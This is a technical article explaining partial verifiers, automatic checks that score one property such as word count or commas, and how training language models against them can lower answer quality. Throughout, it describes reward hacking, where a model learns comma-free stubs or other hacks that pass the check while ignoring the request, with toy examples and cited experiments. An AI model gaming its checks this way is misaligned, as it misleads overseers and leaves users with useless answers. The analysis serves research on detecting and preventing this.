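# Partial verifiers: automatic checks that score one property of an answer and ignore the rest

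## What a partial verifier is and how its verdict becomes a training reward

A partial verifier is a program that checks a text for one property and gives full credit if the property is present, regardless of the rest of the text. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use partial verifiers to grade finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. They also use them in training to supply the reward, a number used to determine which of a model's own responses to make more likely.

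A check's narrowness matters more in training than in benchmarking, because training changes the model. A benchmark that ignores half of each response only produces an incomplete score. In several experiments that trained models against partial checks, constraint scores rose while the answers got worse.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, divide a user's message into a request, which is the task the user wants done, and one or more constraints on the response. For example, "Write a recipe for tiramisu" is a request, and "Do not use any commas" is a constraint. They measure constraint satisfaction as the share of responses that pass the constraint checks. They measure response quality separately, using an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade) to rate how well a response answers the request on a scale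 from 1 to 10. A comma-free sentence about the weather would pass the constraint check even though it doesn't answer the request, while a good recipe with commas would fail.

Programs can test only some constraints. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses the common distinction between hard constraints, such as length and format, which fixed rules or code can verify, and soft constraints, such as style or coherence, which require judging meaning. Partial verifiers check the hard constraints, and they also grade responses to questions that have a known answer.

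### What the program reads

A word-count check splits the response into words, counts them and compares the total with the number in the prompt. It doesn't check which words they are or what order they come in, so one word repeated 300 times satisfies "answer with at least 300 words" just as a coherent answer of that length does.

A keyword check searches the response for a string of characters. Some versions require a minimum number of occurrences, and others forbid the word. The check does not test whether the word belongs in its sentence, or whether it is in a sentence at all.

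Format checks vary more. Simple ones count bullet points or search for a title between double angle brackets. If the prompt requires JSON, a notation for structured data, the program runs the response through a parser, which succeeds or fails. Stricter checks also compare the result with a schema, a list of required fields and their types. NVIDIA's *Scoring* documentation lists a ready-made function for this. A schema check can confirm that the field "ingredients" holds a list of strings, but not that the strings are ingredients.

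Answer-string matching works on questions in mathematics and similar subjects. The program extracts the final answer, perhaps the last number or the text on a marked answer line, and compares it with a stored one. It does not score the reasoning before the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound derivation. This check measures something closer to what the user wanted than a comma count does, since the answer is usually the point of the question.

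In the scoring code that Google Research published for IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this type, the checking function receives only the text of the response, with one exception. The template that tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering also needs the prompt, but only as a string to compare. The code fails a blank response but checks any response with a visible character, so the single word "Sure" passes the no-comma check.

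### Two different faults

A check can give the wrong verdict on the property it scores. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced IFEval, gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the phrase in bold, which adds asterisks to the raw text, a plain string match rejects a response that any reader would accept. A check can also accept a response that lacks the property. For example, a program that drops the opening line before counting words can accept a response that exceeds the word limit. A reward's precision is the share of accepted responses that have the property, so wrongful acceptances lower it. Wrongful rejections instead withhold credit the model has earned.

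A check can also measure its own property correctly and give no information about the rest of the response. Coverage is the share of what matters in a response that the reward takes into account. A comma check is about as precise as a program can be, but its coverage of a recipe is close to zero. Raising coverage requires another source of reward rather than better code, because even a perfect comma detector does not check ingredients such as the mascarpone.

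Low coverage is the fault that defines a partial verifier, and it can run deeper than the request alone. In the dataset behind *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models on complex instructions, about 53% of the constraints are hard and 47% soft. A reward built only from the hard ones would leave nearly half of the user's stated conditions unscored, with the request on top of that. (STAIF handles the soft constraints in a separate training stage.)

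### IFEval and IFBench

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from 25 constraint templates in nine groups, including keywords, length, language, letter case and punctuation. A template has blanks to fill, as in "answer with at least {N} words". Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts began as a base prompt with one to three constraints added at the end. Random combinations can be illogical, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to remove such prompts and rephrase the rest, then edited every prompt by hand.

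One of the prompts appears in the documentation of Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a UK government implementation of the benchmark. It asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with more than 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Each of those last three requirements has its own check, but none of the checks tests whether the response is about Raymond III, so an essay on an unrelated subject could get full marks.

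IFEval reports a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring runs each check on the response as it stands. Loose scoring is meant to avoid failing a response because of added formatting or an introductory or closing line. It makes copies of the response with the asterisks, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") or the last line ("Hope it helps.") removed, in every combination. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this lets in some false passes and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Both scores are reported at prompt level, as the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, and at instruction level, as the share of all constraints met. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

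Less than two years later, models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 templates, and built IFBench to test this. It has 58 new constraints in seven categories (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy). Some are much stranger than IFEval's, such as one that demands a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. The 300 prompts combine these constraints with unreleased user messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its prompt, and the researchers checked samples by hand to avoid cases in which a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. A model should therefore be able to pass an IFBench check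 and still give a good answer. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

IFBench keeps IFEval's strict and loose scoring, along with its narrowness. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIFT* that neither benchmark's metric reflects the main task.

### From a verdict to a number

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, the response gets a score, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well. For chatbots, the score has often come from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to rate responses as a whole. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program. Pyatkin and colleagues call the version for instruction following IF-RLVR, and it uses the same kind of program that grades the benchmarks.

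The training data is simple to make. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public collection of instructions and added constraints to each, using a dictionary of conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. The constraints came from IFEval's templates and from 29 new ones, called IFTrain, which do not overlap with IFBench. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts, and nobody had to write reference answers for them.

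When a prompt carries several constraints, the trainer has to combine the verdicts. Yoon and colleagues take the average. Each check returns a verdict $v$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the reward $R$ for a response with $n$ constraints is the number of passes divided by $n$:

$$R = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}.$$

The formula does not include the request. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum instead of the average. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that focuses on length limits, structural templates and keywords, gives a reward only when a response meets every condition. A response that satisfies two of three constraints scores 0.67 under the average and 0 under the *Rufus-Air* rule. The choice of rule affects how much credit a near miss gets, but not which properties are checked.

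Developers can also use a ready-made reward. *IfEvalScorer*, a component of the PyTorch software library, combines IFEval's four accuracy figures into a reward with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, giving the largest weight to the strict prompt-level score. It also gives a bonus of up to 0.15 for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the proper tags, which is another format check.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

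Most work on IF-RLVR uses the reward to update the model through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The "policy" is the model being trained. One round of GRPO runs as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, Pyatkin and colleagues 16.
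2. The verifier gives each response a reward, $r_1, \dots, r_G$. (DeepSeekMath itself used a trained reward model at this point; the algorithm accepts either.)
3. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, $\mu$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) of responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

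Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the algorithm gives no extra credit to the words that earned the pass. The advantage depends entirely on how the response compares with the others for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A mediocre response in a group of failures is therefore strongly reinforced.

Two devices keep the updates in check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the full objective for pass-or-fail rewards, and in slightly simplified notation it is the average over the group of

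$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is token $t$'s probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. Clipping limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising a favoured token's probability more than 20% above its starting value does not increase the objective further.

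The last term is the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near the reference policy, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For each token, DeepSeekMath estimates the distance between the two as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current model's. If the two probabilities are equal, $q$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the current model has made the token twice as likely, $q$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily moving away from the reference policy is penalized.

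The weight on the KL penalty, $\beta$, varies widely between training runs. DeepSeekMath set it to 0.04, and Yoon and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their main runs. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to zero when they started from base models, which have had no training as assistants. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based verifier, omits the penalty. The choice matters for partial verifiers because the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that can respond to content the verifier doesn't score. But it measures distance from the old model, which is at best a rough proxy for quality.

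### Four tiramisu recipes

In an invented example, a model is given the prompt "Write a recipe for tiramisu. Do not use any commas." and writes four responses. The verifier checks only for commas.

| Response | Commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is your recipe." and nothing more | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Full recipe with the ingredients in a running list | 9 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Full recipe with a single comma in the last step | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
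| Shorter recipe with a note on substitutes | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives advantages of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the stub and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each recipe. (DeepSeekMath does not specify which form of the standard deviation it uses. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes the stub more likely and all three recipes less likely, including the one that failed because of a single comma. The verifier made no mistake, since the stub contains no commas.

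The effect is stronger when the passing response is short. The objective above averages over the tokens of each response, so if the stub is 8 tokens long and a recipe is 400, the push toward each token of the stub is about 150 times as strong as the push against each token of the recipe. The effect is also stronger when passes are rare. A single pass in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, so the harder the constraint, the more a lone success counts, regardless of how the model achieved it.

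If the third recipe had contained no comma, the rewards would be 1, 0, 1, 0 and the advantages +1, −1, +1, −1. Training would then reinforce a complete, correct recipe and an empty stub equally. If all four responses pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the verdicts don't change the model.

In this example, the KL penalty would discourage replying with one bare sentence, since the reference policy presumably seldom answers a recipe request that way. How strongly it does so depends on $\beta$, and the penalty also discourages the change the trainer wanted, towards recipes without commas.

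### Why developers use them anyway

Zhou and colleagues describe human evaluation as slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and note that an LLM judge's verdicts are only as reliable as the model. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", also have no clear standard to judge against. A word counter takes almost no compute, gives the same verdict on the same text every time, and is unaffected by how confident the prose sounds. In tests reported in *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), code also beat an LLM judge at checking length and keywords.

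Programs also remove the need for examples of correct responses. Pyatkin and colleagues compared IF-RLVR with a method that learns from pairs of responses, one that meets all the constraints and one that does not. They collected the pairs by sampling five existing models. These models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and mostly on the same easy ones. A verifier can score attempts at any prompt, even a hard one, without a correct response to compare them with.

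Reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose, is another reason to check structure with a verifier rather than a judge. If a judge is lenient about structure, a model can learn to exploit that. For this reason, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which trains models to write code, advises leaving any structural property that a rule can enforce exactly to the verifier. Its reward still includes a judge alongside the verifier, while the basic form of IF-RLVR uses only a verifier.

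## Why, in theory, optimising one checked property can cost the others

Economists have studied this problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would do less damage. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

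### Paying for one task out of two

In the simplest version of the model, an agent (the worker) divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The effort brings the principal (the employer) a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ and costs the agent $C(t_1,t_2)$. The principal can measure only the first task, so the wage is a fixed sum plus a commission $\alpha$ on measured performance.

The agent adds effort to the measured task until one more unit costs as much as the commission pays, so $C_1=\alpha$, where $C_1$ is the rate at which the agent's cost rises with effort on that task. Extra effort on the other task earns nothing, so the agent stops where $C_2=0$. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a limit, so the agent may still put substantial effort into the other task.

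What happens to the unmeasured task depends on $C_{12}$, the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, perhaps because they use the same hours. Each unit of effort added to the measured task then leads the agent to cut $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units from the unmeasured one. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, the best commission subtracts the value of the lost effort from the value of the gained effort:

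$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Suppose an extra hour on tested skills displaces half an hour of other teaching, and the school values all hours equally. The best commission is then half of what the tested hour is worth. If the extra hour displaces a full hour, the best commission is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a home-repair contractor when the owner can measure speed but not care. They assume that the contractor can move attention freely between the two, and that a job done without any care is worthless. Any commission for speed then leads the contractor to neglect care entirely, so a fixed wage is best.

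The comparison is loose, because a language model has no working hours or wage, but constraints and answers can compete in similar ways. Under a tight word limit, words used for required keywords are not available for the recipe. A model's probabilities also sum to one, so making one kind of response more likely makes others less likely. The model before reinforcement learning is the counterpart of the fixed wage, since it already answers requests without any reward from a constraint check. If competition causes the damage, the damage should be greater when the constraint and the answer conflict more. Training experiments did find larger losses on harder constraints.

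### Attributes missing from the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) drop the worker's private costs and study a machine that optimises whatever objective it is given. A person's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attribute values are possible, and each attribute has a floor, its lowest possible value. The machine's objective, called the proxy, includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can get.

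Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is an exchange argument. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy value, so the process could not have settled there.

An omitted attribute may be tolerable at its floor. But a second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to impossible or undesirable states. Diminishing returns usually produce the second condition, because the more there is of one attribute, the less another unit is worth compared with what it displaces.

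The theorems do not carry over directly to a comma check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy keeps rising as the included attributes rise, so sacrificing an omitted attribute can always raise it further. A pass-or-fail check gives every passing response the same score, so making a comma-free recipe worse cannot raise its score. The exchange argument therefore works only while some responses still fail, which is usually the case in training on hard constraints. The loss also cannot be unlimited when response quality is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, because quality cannot fall below 1.

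### The term a constraint check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues locate the omission in the probability of a response. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints. The second is the response's probability given the request alone, which is high for text that normally answers such a request. The verifier's reward stands in for only the first term.

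In the tiramisu example, the stub "Here is your recipe." scores perfectly on the first term but badly on the second, because few answers to a recipe request look like that. The full recipe with one stray comma scores badly on the first term but well on the second.

An answer's probability given the request is only a proxy for its quality, since dull or repetitive text can be highly predictable. Yoon and colleagues had to account for this when they built a reward that restores the second term.

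### The KL penalty and the ideal optimum

Most training runs include something that resembles the missing term: the KL penalty. In its textbook form, the objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

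$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory from 2007 and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response that passes and 1 for every response that fails. Passing responses all get the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. If the reference policy produces four passing recipes for every passing stub, the optimum does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, this optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the result of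 sampling from the reference policy and discarding every failure. Among all policies that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the reference policy.

The ideal result of IF-RLVR with a KL penalty is thus no worse than rejection sampling. It can lower quality if bad responses pass more often than good ones, but it doesn't make the model stop producing good responses that pass. If a model ends up writing almost only stubs, something else must have caused it.

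Without the penalty, the filtered model and a policy that always repeats one passing response score equally well on the objective, since both earn a reward of 1 every time. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards. It applies to any run with $\beta$ set to zero, including those that Pyatkin and colleagues started from base models.

### An illustrative example with stubs

In this invented example, a model gives two kinds of response to prompts with a hard constraint. Full answers have quality 8 and pass the check 20% of the time, while stubs have quality 1 and pass 95% of the time. Before training, 5% of responses are stubs. Within each kind, quality is the same whether or not the response passes.

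The initial pass rate is $0.95\times0.20+0.05\times0.95=23.75\%$, and the average quality is $0.95\times8+0.05\times1=7.65$.

Suppose training reaches the filtered model. Passing full answers made up 19% of the original output and passing stubs 4.75%, so stubs are 4.75/23.75, or 20%, of the filtered model's output. The average quality is $0.8\times8+0.2\times1=6.6$. Users lose about one point of quality, but every answer now satisfies the constraint.

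A second, more limited learner can change how often it writes stubs, but it can't learn to write full answers that pass more often. If $s$ is the share of stubs, its pass rate is $0.20+0.75s$ and its quality is $8-7s$. It can raise its reward only by writing more stubs, so without a penalty it ends up writing only stubs, with a 95% pass rate and a quality of 1.

A KL penalty slows this learner down, but only a heavy one stops it. Its best ratio of stubs to full answers is

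$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.95-0.20}{\beta}\right),$$

so stubs become the majority once $\beta$ falls below about 0.25. The table compares the two learners at their respective optima.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Unrestricted learner: pass rate | Unrestricted learner: quality | Share-only learner: pass rate | Share-only learner: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.75% | 7.65 | 23.75% | 7.65 |
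| 1 | 45.8% | 7.35 | 27.5% | 7.30 |
| 0.25 | 94.4% | 6.68 | 58.5% | 4.40 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 6.60 | 94.2% | 1.07 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 6.60 | 95% | 1.00 |

(These weights belong to the textbook objective. GRPO rescales rewards within each group and estimates the penalty token by token, so its settings are not directly comparable.)

For the unrestricted learner, writing only stubs is never the best choice. The filtered model passes more often than a policy that always writes stubs, and it is closer to the reference policy, with a KL distance of $-\ln 0.2375\approx1.44$ compared with $\ln 20\approx3.00$. The difference between a quality of 6.6 and a quality of 1 comes entirely from what the learner can change.

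### Why training may miss the optimum

Real training probably falls somewhere between these two learners, and there are several reasons why it might come closer to the second.

One reason is that the filtered model can be hard to represent. A language model writes one token at a time, and to repeat a single passing response it only has to learn the next token at each position. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to adjust its probabilities at every branching point so that all passing responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Dymetman notes that researchers suspect ordinary language models cannot represent the filtered model even when the check is for one particular word. If they can't and $\beta$ is small, a policy that passes slightly more often scores higher than one that stays much closer to the reference policy. The policies that pass most often tend to concentrate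 on a few safe responses.

Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The check accepts a sequence if the first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 possible sequences do. The model's last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At $\beta=0.2$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, whereas the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At $\beta=0.1$ the trained model put 97% on just one of those three. A more flexible version that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small $\beta$, because the steep early gains in pass rate led it to a concentrated policy first. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative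 prediction, not a guarantee.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to a more basic cause, maximising expected reward itself. On this account, the KL term counteracts the pressure to collapse without removing it, and trainers have to tune the term carefully.

Training on one response can also change the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measures this effect using the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's weights to make that response more likely. If two responses have similar gradients, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely. The paper defines a "strategy" as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together in this way. Among correct solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct,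 an open model, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods.

If stubs and full answers form two such groups, reinforcing one comma-free stub makes other stubs more likely too, and the learner behaves somewhat like the share-only learner. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a fixed KL penalty on the groups' shares, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best group once the reward gap between it and the runner-up is large enough relative to $\beta$. The stub formula above is an example with a gap of 0.75. Their evidence concerns methods of solving mathematics problems, though, and they did not test whether stubs form a group.

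Collapse alone doesn't make answers worse. All nine valid sequences in Dymetman's toy model are equally good, and a language model that always gave the same excellent recipe would lose variety but not quality. But with a partial verifier, the responses that pass most reliably may be bad in ways it doesn't check.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive which kind of response wins. They treat GRPO as a competition between classes of response, similar to natural selection, and study a grader that makes mistakes. Their result depends only on $J$, the pass rate of good responses minus the pass rate of bad ones, so it also covers a check that makes no mistakes but ignores quality. With $s$ as the share of bad responses, $\eta$ as the learning rate and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the reward, the share changes at the rate

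$$\dot s=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2.$$

Bad responses die out when $J$ is positive and take over when it is negative. In the stub example, $J=0.20-0.95=-0.75$, so stubs take over. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted verdicts. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

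The equation also implies that stubs spread slowly at first. With the example's numbers, they spread about 24 times as fast when they make up half of all responses as when they make up 5%, so a run can look healthy for a long time. If the model never writes a stub, $s$ stays at zero, because training can only reinforce responses that the model samples.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

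Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for the damage. They call a response correct if it does the whole task, and a hack if the verifier accepts it although it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of hacks among accepted responses. The probability of a correct response is then $p(1-q)$. A dot marks a rate of change over training, so correctness changes at the rate

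$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

The first part is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. The second is the correctness lost because accepted responses shift towards hacks. Moya and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, under which the average reward can never fall. Their Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

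$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The proposition requires the probabilities to change smoothly and the acceptance rate to stay above zero. The analysis also assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. An accurate constraint check automatically accepts every correct response if "correct" means a good answer that also satisfies the constraint. Under that definition, a full recipe with commas is incorrect when the constraint forbids commas.

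In the stub example, the share-only learner meets the condition from the start, when $p=0.2375$ and $q=0.2$. Each percentage point added to the share of stubs lowers correctness by 0.8 points through the shift towards hacks and raises it by only 0.6 through the higher acceptance rate. Correct responses fall from 19% of the output towards zero as the pass rate climbs.

A second proposition explains why $q$ grows, in terms of the average gradient direction for each group: $\bar s_G$ for correct responses, $\bar s_H$ for hacks and $\bar s_N$ for rejected responses. The share of hacks among accepted responses rises exactly when

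$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The second term, which is never negative, arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour hacks even more. If it is negative and large enough to outweigh the second term, training reduces the share of hacks. In the stub example, the first term is about −0.003 and the second is 0.2, so the growth comes from self-reinforcement.

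Moya and colleagues tested the predictions on contextual bandits, which are one-step choice problems. When hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses, correctness declined throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When they made up 10%, reward and correctness both improved over the whole recorded run.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. The model was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. The hint made cheating unusually easy, so the experiment shows that the mechanism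 can occur in a language model but doesn't measure how strong it is in ordinary training.

Anyone who watches only the reward would miss this. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, including every response, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted responses are hacks, so more data from the same verifier doesn't help. For the same reason, a penalty that uses only the policy and the verifier cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses too.

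### When neglect does no harm

The filtered model gives a simple test. If $Q$ is quality and $V$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, filtering changes average quality by

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid V=1]-\mathbb{E}[Q]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q,V)}{P(V=1)},$$

with everything on the right measured before training. Quality falls if good responses pass less often than average and rises if they pass more often. In the stub example the covariance is about −0.249, and dividing by 0.2375 gives the drop of 1.05 points from 7.65 to 6.6.

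Optimising the checked property can easily improve the others too. If the constraint is "answer with at least 300 words", a one-line stub always fails, so both learners in the example would stop writing stubs and average quality would rise to 8. However, a model that already pads its answers with repeated words might learn to pad more. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem can similarly improve the reasoning, if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than guessing does. The corresponding case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is complementary tasks, where $C_{12}$ is negative and effort on the measured task makes the other one easier. The best commission is then higher than it would be if the tasks were independent.

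Leaving properties unscored is also harmless if training doesn't change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy scores the included attributes as the person values them. The KL penalty is a less precise form of the same restriction.

They also prove a local result for a machine that reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so improves an included one. If the proxy includes the attributes that, at the starting point, matter most for the resources they use, small improvements in the proxy raise utility. This result favours checks on a final answer over checks on punctuation, and short training runs over long ones.

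### How large the loss would be

None of these results predicts how much quality a real training run will lose. In the stub example, the same verifier and starting model produce a final quality of 6.6 or 1, depending on what the learner can change. If the share-only learner stops when its pass rate reaches 50%, its quality is 5.2. If stubs make up 0.1% of the initial output instead of 5%, the filtered model loses almost nothing, with a quality of 7.97. A share-only learner without a penalty still ends at 1 in that case if it trains for long enough.

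Which of these outcomes occurs depends on quantities such as how often poor answers pass compared with good ones, how common poor answers are at the start, and how far an update to one response spreads to others. These quantities are hard to know in advance, vary from prompt to prompt, and change during training. Huang and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for the reward gap relative to $\beta$, but its value depends on the reference policy's mix of strategies. Moya and colleagues' condition contains $q$, which a trainer can estimate only by judging accepted responses by some means other than the verifier.

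## Training experiments in which constraint scores rose and answers got worse

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open language models. Its developers coined the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) and used constraint checks as one of the rewards. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits Tülu 3's developers with the first study of how models trained this way learn to satisfy surface constraints while ignoring what the user wanted.

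### Early stopping in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 team started with a model already trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. They then trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, on about 30,000 prompts. Half were requests with constraints from IFEval's templates, and the rest were mathematics problems with known answers.

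In trial runs on only constraint prompts, the team varied the KL weight $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, some responses had no meaningful content. The team published a few examples but did not count how often this happened. Its numerical evidence of over-optimisation came from runs on mathematics problems, where models that moved further from the reference policy usually had lower average scores across all the benchmarks.

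To limit the damage, the team tried heavier KL penalties and tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps. It released a version from before the end of the run, chosen for its combined results on IFEval and a mathematics benchmark. This version scored 82.4 on IFEval, up from 81.1 before reinforcement learning, and its general answers did not get worse. Some discarded runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The team dropped the constraint prompts for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, because they had helped little in early runs.

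Guo and colleagues object that stopping early only gives up some constraint-following to preserve general ability, without fixing the cause of the problem. The small gain on IFEval fits that description. Later experiments that trained models harder on constraints give a better idea of what early stopping had prevented.

### A drop on ordinary requests

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, returned to the same 8-billion-parameter DPO model. They took requests from Tülu 3's own training data and attached up to six constraints to each. More constraints per prompt generally gave higher scores, even though IFEval never uses more than three. They also widened the range of numbers that could fill a template's blanks. The reward for a response to a prompt with $n$ constraints was

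$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i,$$

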